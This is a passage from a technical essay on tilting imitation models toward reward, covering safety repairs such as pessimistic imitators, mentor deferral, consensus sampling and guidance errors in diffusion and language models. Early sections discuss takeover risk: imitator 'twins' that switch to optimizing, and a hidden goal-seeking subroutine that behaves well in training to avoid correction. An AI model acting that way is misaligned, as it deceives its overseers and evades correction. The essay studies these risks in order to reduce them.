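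Cohen and Hutter reject an argument from the researcher David Krueger that resembles the theorem. He suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to fit all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people nearly everywhere, but like perfect optimizers in a few special contexts, is needlessly complicated. Besides, even the most thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success.

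The twins in the theorem are such complicated models. They act like people until E and like optimizers afterwards, and their extra length is why their weight is so low. If that weight is one in a billion, someone who only samples from the imitator will almost never see a twin take over, but an optimizer that gains enough from the switch will look for it. So imitation can be safe at w = 0 while heavy optimization of the same imitator is not. Cohen and Hutter make a similar distinction when they say regulators can treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term.

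They also reply to the worry that a goal-seeking subroutine could form inside an imitator, predict well during training to avoid being changed, and pursue its own goals later. They argue that training would gradually remove such a subroutine because it would not make predictions more accurate. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how future systems are built.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is more pessimistic about imitation, because a language model learns from nearly everyone who writes, including malicious people, and a prompt can make it imitate any of them. Many of them, in the position of an AI system, might try to preserve themselves or gain more freedom. The imitator also wouldn't be limited to one person's abilities, since it could draw on more knowledge than any individual has, use fast software tools and run many copies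 of itself that cooperate.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator continuing a story about a machine that conquers the world writes what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to conquer the world. This argument is weaker for an imitator that can act through tools at great speed. Nobody has taken total control, but that may be because people show restraint or because those who wanted to lacked the means, and the historical record can't easily show which. An ambitious character running as a million copies would also be in a situation that no person has faced. Tilting is riskier still if the untilted imitator is more likely to act badly in that situation than in ordinary conversation.

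### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair is to use a different imitator as the anchor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that considers several hypotheses about how the person behaves and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

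Here is how that might work for the customer-service replies, with three invented hypotheses that the imitator finds equally plausible.

| | Standard apology | Careful fix | False promise | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 29% | 1% | |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis C | 75% | 25% | 0% | |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 68.3% | 31.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator (minimum) | 60% | 25% | 0% | 15% |

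With the earlier scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a weight of 5, the ordinary imitator makes false promises 61% of the time after tilting, while the pessimistic one still never makes them, because under two hypotheses the person wouldn't.

The guarantee needs only one line of algebra. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the minimum can't exceed it, so for every action x,

pessimist(x) ≤ person(x)

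Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, and therefore

KL(policy‖pessimist) ≥ KL(policy‖person)

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimist is also within 10 nats of the person. This removes the problem in the coin example, where closeness to the imitator implied nothing about closeness to people. It also improves the limit on how often rare acts occur. If an engineer treats asking for help as one more possible output, with a score between 0 and R, the earlier proof applies, and a single tilted reply is a threat at most exp(wR) times as often as the person's own reply would be.

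The guarantee depends on keeping the true hypothesis in the set. The imitator ranks hypotheses by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting weight, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If that starting weight is one in a billion and an engineer wants 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 billion. In practice, the engineer has to estimate the starting weight. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more hypotheses in the set, so they disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often.

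Requests become rarer with experience. The proof shows that the cubed probabilities of making a request at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. This still allows many requests. For example, a probability that falls as t^(−0.4), where t is the number of steps so far, would meet the condition and produce about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

In a toy test, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It considered roughly half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. A client would quit after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. A client wanted a recommendation in three out of every eight steps, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

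Nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the group covers every relevant possibility. The pessimist can also be so uncertain that no useful policy stays close to it. In the extreme case, it gives every action zero probability and can only ask for help.

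It may also hold back useful work. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another noted that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would not have taken the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying near human behaviour could limit a very capable system, and hope for performance that is somewhat superhuman without being catastrophic. In an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter proposed a cautious agent that pursues reward instead of imitating, hoping it would surpass its human mentor. They proved that it does so in a toy case, but had only informal arguments for complex ones.

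### Newer versions of the repair

The more recent *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops the same idea of deferring in unfamiliar situations, but drops the KL penalty and lets the agent maximize its expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could fall as low as −L, for some large L. After long experience, it expects good rewards in familiar conditions. After something unprecedented, it can't rule out a reward of −L, so its expected reward drops. If its expected reward falls to −1 or lower, a trusted mentor takes over.

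The agent is cautious because past data can't rule out simple hypotheses about what follows a new event, which is also why the ordinary imitator was exploitable. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the event's description length in bits and C is a constant, the agent will never cause the event before a mentor has. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and their upper limit on the number of safety handovers rises in proportion to L, so broader protection could mean many more handovers. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it treats beneficial new events like dangerous ones. It might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

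*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test of novelty. Its agent acts alone when its state is close to one it has already asked a mentor about, and otherwise asks the mentor. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, though it never observes the true probability of catastrophe.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that engineers can already run. It combines several models, s of which should be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. The method picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability that each model gives to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. If two models give an output a probability of 1% and a third gives it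 30%, then with s = 2 the chance of acceptance is about 9%. After a fixed number of rejected rounds, the method gives no answer. Its risk of a harmful output is at most that number of rounds times the average risk of the s safest models.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with an image generator and 30 prompts. Two sources made ordinary pictures, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its pictures. Picking a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, while consensus sampling returned none. It returned no picture at all for 37% of prompts when limited to one round, but returned one for every prompt when allowed four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of pictures with hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%.

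*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method's security, and proposes excluding models that seem unsafe on a given task. Kalai and colleagues' limit on risk holds even when some models are hostile, so an attack can raise the risk to that limit but not above it.

Long texts are harder because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long reply, and the procedure then rarely answers. Agreement also can't protect against a behaviour that none of the models rules out. For example, several models might all continue a silent lesson with more silence.

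## Whether guided diffusion models sample the distribution the weight names

The ceiling on rare acts and the repairs that rely on a more cautious imitator both depend on the system sampling from the tilted distribution its weight specifies. Many image generators and experimental robot controllers are diffusion models. With the usual kind of guidance, these models sample from that distribution at weights of 0 and 1, but seldom at other weights.

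### How guidance changes each step

To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to real pictures, from a slight amount to enough to hide the picture completely, and a network learns to estimate that noise. The estimate also gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture would raise its log-probability fastest.

To make a new picture, a sampler starts from static. At each step the network estimates the direction, the sampler moves the picture slightly along it, and the noise level drops. One standard sampler, DDPM, also adds fresh noise at every step. Another, DDIM, adds none, so the initial static fully determines the picture. Without guidance, and with small enough steps, both produce the same distribution.

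Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol used for their corgis, adds a second push. The classifier learns from noisy pictures, and the sampler adds w times the direction that raises the logarithm of its probability for the label fastest. Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier. One network learns to denoise pictures both with and without their labels, and the sampler follows

unconditional direction + w · (conditional direction − unconditional direction)

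By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is the guidance that a perfect classifier would give. The sampler ignores the label at w = 0, does ordinary conditional sampling at w = 1, and extrapolates beyond the conditional prediction when w is above 1.

### Tilting before and after the noise

The tilted distribution, p(x) · p(corgi | x)^w, describes finished pictures. Sampling from it correctly requires the directions that come from tilting the distribution of finished pictures first and then adding noise. Guidance instead tilts the distribution of noisy pictures, which generally gives different directions.

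A perfect classifier's probability for a noisy picture is an average over the finished pictures that could lie behind it. Tilting first therefore multiplies the noisy picture's probability by

the average of p(corgi | x)^w

while guidance multiplies it by

(the average of p(corgi | x))^w

Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become a definite corgi or a definite cat. At w = 3, the correct factor for its probability, relative to a picture certain to become a corgi, is one half. Guidance uses one eighth, which is four times too small. At w = 10, the factor is 512 times too small. Above a weight of 1, guidance penalizes ambiguity too heavily, mostly in the early steps, when nearly every picture is ambiguous.

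Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the resulting distribution for samplers that add no fresh noise. It is proportional to

exact tilt · exp(−½ · w · (w − 1) · D(x))

where D(x) adds up the squared gap between the conditional and unconditional directions along the path that ends at x, counting each moment in proportion to the rate of noising. The factor w · (w − 1) is zero at weights of 0 and 1. It is 6 at w = 3 and 90 at w = 10, although the paths change with the weight too. The correction also cancels out if D(x) is the same for every output.

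The mismatch vanishes at w = 1, so it can't explain why Dhariwal and Nichol's corgis were unconvincing at that weight. The cause must have been their networks or their step size.

### One weight, two samplers

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, work out a case in which every direction is exact. The unconditional and conditional distributions are bell curves with the same centre and variances of 2 and 1, respectively. The table gives the output variance, calculated from their formulas. The last column shows the weight at which an exact tilt would be as narrow as DDIM's output.

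| Weight set | Exact tilt | DDPM | DDIM | Exact-tilt weight matching DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 1,023 |

At a weight of 5, DDIM produces outputs as concentrated as an exact tilt with a weight of 31. Switching to DDPM at the same weight would change the behaviour a great deal.

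Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, with very small steps, guided DDPM alternates between ordinary conditional denoising and moves that sharpen the picture toward a noisy tilt with weight 2w − 1. When w is 3, for example, the noisy tilt has weight 5.

The extra concentration is an inefficient way to get outputs that fit the label. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) compares guided samples with the exact tilt for two overlapping bell curves in a plane. When both fitted the label about equally well, the exact tilt had a smaller KL divergence from the original data.

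### Samples at the edge of the data

The mismatch can also remove the ceiling on rare acts. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) considers two equally common classes that never overlap. Every finished output belongs to exactly one class, so p(class | x) is always 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. The exact tilt is therefore the same at every positive weight, and it makes no output more than twice as likely as the imitator does.

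For two classes on separate stretches of a line, the paper proves that a high guidance weight pushes nearly all samples from the chosen class into a strip at the edge farthest from the other class. Suppose the outermost strip contains 1% of the class, and so 0.5% of what the imitator produces. The exact tilt would place 1% of samples there, but with guidance the share approaches 100% as the weight grows, which is 200 times the imitator's rate. This happens without any scoring error, and nothing in the label favours the edge. Samples may concentrate at the edge slowly as the weight grows, though, because the proven width of the strip only halves between a weight of 10 and a weight of 10,000.

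If the classes overlap, guided samples can fall outside the usual range. For two bell curves of variance 1 centred at −1 and +1, with guidance toward the right-hand one, the distribution the weight names peaks near 1.3 at w = 3 and near 2.5 at w = 100. Solving the guided equations with exact directions gives a median sample near 2 at w = 3 and near 10 at w = 100.

Errors in the network make this worse. A guided path heading for the edge of a class first overshoots into a region with almost no training data, then returns. If the estimated directions are wrong there, the path may not return. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any amount of error, however small, there are cases where a large enough weight sends nearly every sample outside the data. Better training raises this threshold very slowly. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, making the error ten billion times smaller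 raises it by only about half. The proof places the error where it does the most harm, so a typical network may do better.

Based on this, Chidambaram and colleagues propose using the largest weight at which paths move toward their final positions without overshooting. They tested this rule on artificial data and image datasets. It needs no human ratings, but it is designed only to produce good samples of the label, so it would not detect a label that poorly represents what people want.

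Image models show similar problems. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the length of the internal vectors that Stable Diffusion 3.5 turns into pictures. As the weight rose, the vectors grew longer and the pictures became oversaturated. The researchers prove that guidance moves samples outward whenever the chosen class lies on the outside of the data. Their remedy rotates the model's prediction toward the label instead of extrapolating, and limits its length to about 1.4 times that of the conditional prediction.

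### Filling in blanks

Some diffusion models write text by starting with blanks and filling them in a few at a time. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, solve the guided equations for one and two blanks. With one blank, guidance samples exactly the tilted distribution at every weight, but with two it generally does so only at special weights, such as 1, or when the chosen class shares no words with the others.

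Suppose an imitator writes four two-word messages equally often. The first word is A or B, and the second is C or D. The table applies the two-blank formula at w = 3.

| Message | Probability that it is good | Exact tilt | Guided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 100% | 80% | 73% |
| A D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B C | 50% | 10% | 16% |
| B D | 50% | 10% | 11% |

Messages that start with A are good half the time, as are messages that start with B, so guidance gives A no advantage when the model fills the first blank first. The exact tilt would favour A because of how good the best message, A C, is.

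Guidance is weaker than the exact tilt here, but it was stronger in the bell-curve examples. An engineer therefore can't correct for the mismatch by assuming that the real weight is always higher than the nominal one.

### When the exact tilt leaves the data too

Exact sampling wouldn't always keep outputs close to the data. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that the unconditional half of a real model is usually cruder than the conditional half. In their one-dimensional example, the conditional distribution is an equal mix of two bell curves centered at −3 and +3, and the unconditional distribution is a single bell curve centered at 0. All three curves have a variance of 1.

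The exact tilt is proportional to

p(x | label)^w · p(x)^(1 − w)

and at w = 3 it has peaks near −9 and +9. Only about one conditional sample in 740 lies more than 6 units from zero, but 99.9% of the tilted distribution does.

The crude unconditional model causes this. If it were accurate, conditioning on a label that applies to one output in ten could not make any output more than ten times as likely, as with the earlier pass/fail rewards. In this example, the ratio p(x | label)/p(x) is nearly 3 billion at x = 9. Classifier-free guidance uses the logarithm of this ratio as a score. That score has no maximum here, so the ceiling on rare acts gives no protection, even with perfect sampling.

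Pfrommer and colleagues derive the guided density exactly. At w = 3, guidance first stretches the conditional distribution, moving the peaks to ±9 and tripling their variance. It then multiplies the result by a factor that favours outputs near 0, which is where the sampler ends up when its starting noise is zero. By their formula, the final density peaks near ±8.25. About 95% of positive guided samples lie between 5.2 and 10.5, compared with 7.0 to 11.0 for the exact tilt. About 93% of all guided samples are more than 6 units from zero. In this example, the sampler's error brings outputs slightly closer to the data, but they are still much too far away.

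The same analysis shows that guidance does not always reduce the samples to a single output. However large the weight, the factor that pulls samples inward is never narrower than a bell curve with the same variance as the original peaks. The paper calls this bounded collapse. In the example, both peaks remain at every weight.

To look for this in image models, Pfrommer and colleagues chose prompts that gave two kinds of picture about equally often at w = 1, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated pictures from 512 starting noises at each weight. As the weight rose, so did the share of the kind that resembled the near-zero-noise picture, as predicted, but some of the other kind remained even at high weights. (A start of exactly zero noise often gave distorted pictures, so they removed only the coarse part of the noise.)

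The bound assumes that the unconditional bell curve is as narrow as each conditional peak. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, the unconditional curve is wider, and DDIM's variance shrinks toward zero. Even when the bound holds, it keeps the samples varied but not necessarily similar to the data, as the peaks near ±8.25 show.

### Planning and robot control

Diffusion models can also produce actions. A model trained on recordings of a robot imitates the recorded actions, and guidance can push it toward actions that reach a goal. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats the guidance weight as a measure of how far to improve on the recordings.

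An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the imitator's average choice in the same situation, if the imitator takes over afterwards. The theorem is that multiplying the imitator's probabilities by any function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises gives a policy that earns at least as much as the imitator. Raising the function to a power w keeps both properties, so every weight w from zero up is safe in this sense. The theorem compares each weight only with the imitator, so it does not establish that a weight of 3 earns more than a weight of 1. It also assumes exact sampling and perfectly known advantages.

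In one set of simulated tasks, the model learned from recordings labelled with the goal the robot later reached. At w = 0 the goal has no effect on its actions, and at w = 1 it imitates how the recorded robot reached that goal. The table gives success rates for the flow-matching version of the method, which is closely related to diffusion.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 0% | 4% | 30% |
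| Humanoid in a medium maze | 2% | 8% | 19% |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 1% | 13% | 37% |
| Moving two cubes, from camera images | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 0% | 46% | 41% |
| Average of all 24 tasks | 3% | 17% | 22% |

Increasing w from 1 to 3 raised the success rate on 17 tasks, lowered it on 3 and left 4 unchanged, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On average, most of the benefit was already present at w = 1, where guidance has no mismatch. These results are good evidence that a modest weight can improve on imitation, but they don't show that the improvement at w = 3 comes from the exact tilt.

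A second set of experiments makes that doubtful. Frans and colleagues used a separately learned estimate of each action's value and labelled an action "good" if its advantage was zero or more. With this label, the exact tilt discards below-average actions and gives the same distribution at every positive weight. Yet they found that changing the weight could still improve performance. Since the target stays the same, the extra improvement must come from the sampler's mismatch with it or from errors in the network. One plausible explanation is the effect Chidambaram and colleagues describe, in which guidance pushes samples away from the rejected class, here the bad actions.

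Raising the weight helped only up to what Frans and colleagues call a divergence point. That point can be found without retraining, because one trained model can run at any weight, whereas a KL coefficient usually needs a new training run for each value. But the tests were all in simulation, and on a real robot someone would have to find the divergence point without using a weight above it.

Guidance by predicted reward has a similar flaw. *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the planner Diffuser trains its guidance network to minimize squared error, which produces a biased policy. A network trained this way learns the average reward of the plans that a noisy plan could become. Exact guidance needs the logarithm of the average of exp(w · r), where r is the reward and w is the guidance weight. If a noisy plan is equally likely to end with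 a reward of 0 or 1, then at w = 5 guidance by the average reward adds 2.5 to the plan's log-probability, while exact guidance adds 4.3. Some methods learn the right quantity, but they need an extra network with a more complicated training objective.

Guidance can also make models that generate whole sequences of movement produce motion that the real machine could not carry out. *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (2024) uses a guidance coefficient to steer artificial training data toward the behaviour of a new policy. The paper tunes the coefficient to keep errors in the simulated physics low when that policy differs greatly from the recorded one. It treats a middle weight as a compromise between data that is relevant to the new policy and data that is physically possible.

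### What corrections cost

Sequential Monte Carlo is meant to sample from the exact tilted distribution by generating many samples, called particles, in parallel. At intervals, it weights the particles, duplicates those with high weights and drops those with low ones.

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues derive the weights for classifier-free guidance in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025). A particle's log-weight grows at a rate proportional to w · (w − 1) times the squared gap between the conditional and unconditional directions. This is the penalty in Jiang and Ma's formula with the opposite sign, so resampling restores the outputs that guidance made too rare.

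The weights take almost no extra computation because the sampler has already computed both directions, but 64 particles need 64 times the computation of one. They yield 64 outputs, though many may be near-copies descended from the same few earlier particles.

The correction is exact only with unlimited particles. Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* that the random part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many particles. Adding particles doesn't reduce the error that comes from the network, the finite number of steps or any approximations in the weights. More particles can therefore close the part of the gap that the noise-and-tilt mismatch causes, but not the part that comes from a poor model.

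In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, one could reweight DDPM's outputs at w = 3 to match the exact tilt, and they would be about as informative as 96% as many exact samples. But a picture can vary in thousands of ways, and with 100 independent directions like this one, that figure would fall to about 1%. For DDIM, the reweighting fails at w = 3 even in one dimension, because the outputs are so narrowly spread that the weights have infinite variance. Resampling during generation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) mentions an earlier report that the effective number of samples collapsed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images.

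Skreta and colleagues report that their correction improved both text-to-image generation and the design of molecules with several desired properties. These results support its practical value, but better images are not necessarily closer to the exact tilt. In Pfrommer and colleagues' example, a perfect correction would have moved the peaks from ±8.25 to ±9, further from the data.

*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) uses extra passes through the network instead of running many particles for each output. Its method makes a picture with little or no guidance, adds some noise back, removes it with guidance, and repeats the last two steps.

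Varying the weight from step to step is an option that needs less computation. Jiang and Ma note that the rate of noising typically changes about a hundredfold during sampling, so a constant weight has most of its effect in the noisiest steps. In their tests on three versions of Stable Diffusion, shifting some of that effect to later steps reduced oversaturation at high weights and improved the balance between variety and fit to the prompt.

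Chen and colleagues try to sample the exact tilt more directly. They choose a target weight, estimate how the KL divergence from the guided samples to that tilt changes with the weight schedule, and adjust the weight at every step to reduce it. On two image models, the learned schedules matched or improved on the trade-offs of constant weights. The method brings the samples closer to the distribution that the target weight specifies, but it guides the sampler with a separate weight at each step instead of one constant weight.

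## Whether language models reach the distribution the weight names

Guided diffusion models miss the tilted distribution because they apply the score to half-finished images. Language models have a similar problem with half-finished text. They write one word at a time, but the score usually depends on the whole reply, so the correct probability of the next word depends on everything that could follow it.

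Let c be the text so far and v a possible next word. Under the exact tilt, the probability of v is proportional to

p(v | c) · M(c, v)

where M(c, v) is the average of exp(w · r(x)) over all the ways the imitator might finish the text after v. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the number of possible endings grows exponentially with the length still to write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 100 words to go, there are about 10^470 endings, far too many for any computer to add up.

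The sum is easy to compute when there are few possible endings. In their science-question test, Wang and colleagues could sample from the exact tilted distribution because every answer was a single letter. Rejection sampling avoids the sum because it scores only complete replies. This makes exact sampling possible at moderate weights, given enough draws, but developers usually choose methods that need less computation.

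### Tilting word by word

The approximation that takes the least compute is to reweight each word as the model writes it. This can miss the intended distribution, for example when the aim is to square the imitator's probabilities for whole texts. Squaring a text's probability multiplies p(x) by itself, which is an exponential tilt at w = 1 with the text's log-probability as its score.

Suppose a text's first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each text starting with A has probability 0.06, while B has only one continuation. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives A a total of 10 · 0.06², or 0.036, and B 0.4², or 0.16, so A's share falls to 18%. Squaring word by word compares 0.6² with 0.4² at the first word, so A's share rises to 69%.

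Lowering a language model's temperature, a standard setting, raises the probabilities for each next word to a power and rescales them to sum to one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that this is the same as raising whole-text probabilities to a power. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the two resulting distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-word texts. For example, the first word might be A, with probability 99% and a million equally likely second words, or B, with probability 1% and only one possible second word. Squaring the probabilities word by word raises A to 99.99%, while squaring whole-text probabilities raises B to 99%.

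In that example, the approximation stays much closer to the imitator than the exact version does. The exact version makes a rare opening dominant only because what follows it is predictable.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the correction that would make the word-by-word method exact. After raising a word's probability to the chosen power, the sampler must multiply the result by the sum of its continuations' probabilities, each raised to the same power. In the first example this factor is 10 · 0.1², or 0.1, for A and 1 for B, which restores B's 82%. Their method estimates the factor by having the model write a few trial continuations for each of the most likely next words. Because the resulting probabilities are ratios of estimates, they are slightly biased, but a statistical correction makes the bias shrink with the square of the number of trials.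 *Power-SMC* (2026) instead has the model write several texts at a low temperature and corrects them with sequential Monte Carlo, as Skreta and colleagues did for guided diffusion.

Karan and Du revise a single draft instead. Their sampler picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that compares the probabilities of the old and new texts as wholes. With enough revisions, the result follows the whole-text distribution exactly. They used a power of 4 and ten revisions for each block of 192 tokens, and generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

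Ten revisions may be too few to change a choice made early in an answer. If a model chooses its method of proof at the 10th token of a 1,000-token answer, only about one random cut in a hundred falls early enough to change that choice. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu therefore cut more often at points where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved in their tests.

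| Sampling method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.1% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| Word by word (low temperature) | 68.3% | 55.8% | 33.1% |
| Whole text, random cuts | 73.1% | 59.8% | 32.4% |
| Whole text, cuts at uncertain points | 79.0% | 59.9% | 34.1% |

The methods in the last two rows have the same target, but the last method's texts were more likely under the original model, which suggests that random cuts kept the sampler from reaching it. Even so, the word-by-word approximation achieved most of the gain on all three tests.

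Getting closer to the target doesn't always help, because the most likely texts aren't always good. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to a 4-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the sampler solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Always taking the most likely next word solved 11.1%. Across all the competition problems tested, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is very predictable, so a target that rewards predictability favours it.

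### Guiding by the average reward

A language model can use a separate scorer to estimate how well each partial text is likely to turn out, and use that estimate to guide what it writes. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) uses the average reward the imitator would earn by continuing the text. This is the wrong average, as it is in the diffusion planner Diffuser, because the exact tilt requires M(c, v).

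Suppose the imitator is equally likely to write A or B. After A, the reward is always 1. After B, it is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Both have an average reward of 1, so guidance by averages leaves them equally likely. At w = 1, M is e, or 2.7, for A and 0.1 · exp(10) + 0.9, or about 2,203, for B, so the exact tilt picks B 99.9% of the time. Favoring B is sensible if the model writes the rest of the text itself, because it can steer toward the continuation worth 10. At w = 0.1, the exact tilt picks B only 51% of the time, so the two methods nearly agree at small weights.

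Guidance by averages can also move further from the imitator than the exact tilt does and get a lower average reward. Suppose B is now a rare choice, with a probability of 1% and a certain reward of 5, while A still has the uncertain reward of 0 or 10. At w = 2, guidance by averages picks B 97% of the time, and its average reward is 5.2 at a distance of 4.4 nats from the imitator. The exact tilt almost always picks A and steers toward the reward of 10, at a distance of 2.3 nats.

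Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, fix this by training a network to predict, from each partial text, the whole distribution of the imitator's final reward. They can then compute the right average in one line of arithmetic and use the same network at many weights. On school mathematics problems, their method was more accurate than two methods that guide by average reward, and it stayed closer to the original model.

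Even with the wrong average, the ceiling on rare acts still holds if the estimates are accurate. At each word, guidance multiplies the imitator's probability by exp(w · average after the word) and divides by a normalizing constant. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so this constant is at least exp(w · average before the word). Each word therefore multiplies the ratio of the text's guided probability to its probability under the imitator by at most exp(w · rise in the average). Over a whole text, the rises add up to at most R, the range of the reward, so guidance makes the text at most exp(wR) times as likely as the imitator does.

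Errors in the estimates can destroy this protection. If each estimate can be off by 0.01 in either direction, the limit grows by a factor of up to exp(0.02w) per word. Over 1,000 words at w = 5, that is a factor of up to exp(100). The errors would all have to favour the same text, but guidance would tend to find a text that the network overrates at every step. Zhou, Wang and colleagues try to reduce such errors by training the network on texts that the guided model has begun as well as on the imitator's.

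### Luck

The exact tilt assumes the agent controls everything in x. If x includes events in the world, the tilt also makes lucky events more likely, which no agent can do.

In the first version of the A and B example, B could instead be a lottery ticket. An agent that copies the tilt's choices at w = 1 still buys the ticket 99.9% of the time, but the ticket wins only one time in ten. The agent's average reward is 1, the same as before tilting, but it usually gets nothing. If the ticket wins only one time in a hundred, the agent buys it 98.8% of the time, and tilting toward higher reward lowers the average reward from the imitator's 0.55 to 0.11.

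Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the formula behind this behaviour and the known fix. With a weight of 1, the tilt values an action at

reward now + log(average of exp(value of what comes next))

where the average runs over the world's possible responses. One excellent outcome can dominate that average, however likely the bad ones are. The fix holds the world's probabilities fixed and values the action at

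reward now + average value of what comes next

The agent still uses the exponential average over its own later choices, because it controls them. In the lottery example, the agent is now indifferent when the ticket is one-in-ten and chooses A 71% of the time when it is one-in-a-hundred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the first formula's optimism an artifact of exact inference. The KL-penalized objective gives the corrected version automatically if the penalty applies only to the agent's own choices.

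Agents that learn by imitating successful records can make the same mistake. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling game in which agents that learn to reproduce high scores fail even with unlimited data, because some of the recorded high scores came from luck. The paper proposes having the agent aim for goals that don't depend on chance, such as an average score. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes the same bias in planning methods that start by assuming success.

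This problem arises when a model's actions have random results, as when a customer answers, a program returns an error or a market moves, but not when the model writes a single reply. Q♯'s simple formula assumes no such randomness, so an engineer who reused it for an agent with tools would get the optimistic version. The fix stops the agent from relying on luck but, as Liu's result implies, does not restore the simple limit on rare acts.

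### Choosing among several replies

Best-of-n uses only complete replies, so it needs no estimates of how a sentence will end. Its distance from the imitator has a simple formula. Rank the imitator's outputs by score from 0 to 1, so that a random draw has a uniformly distributed rank u. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore n · u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

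KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 nats for n = 100. Ties between outputs can only reduce it.

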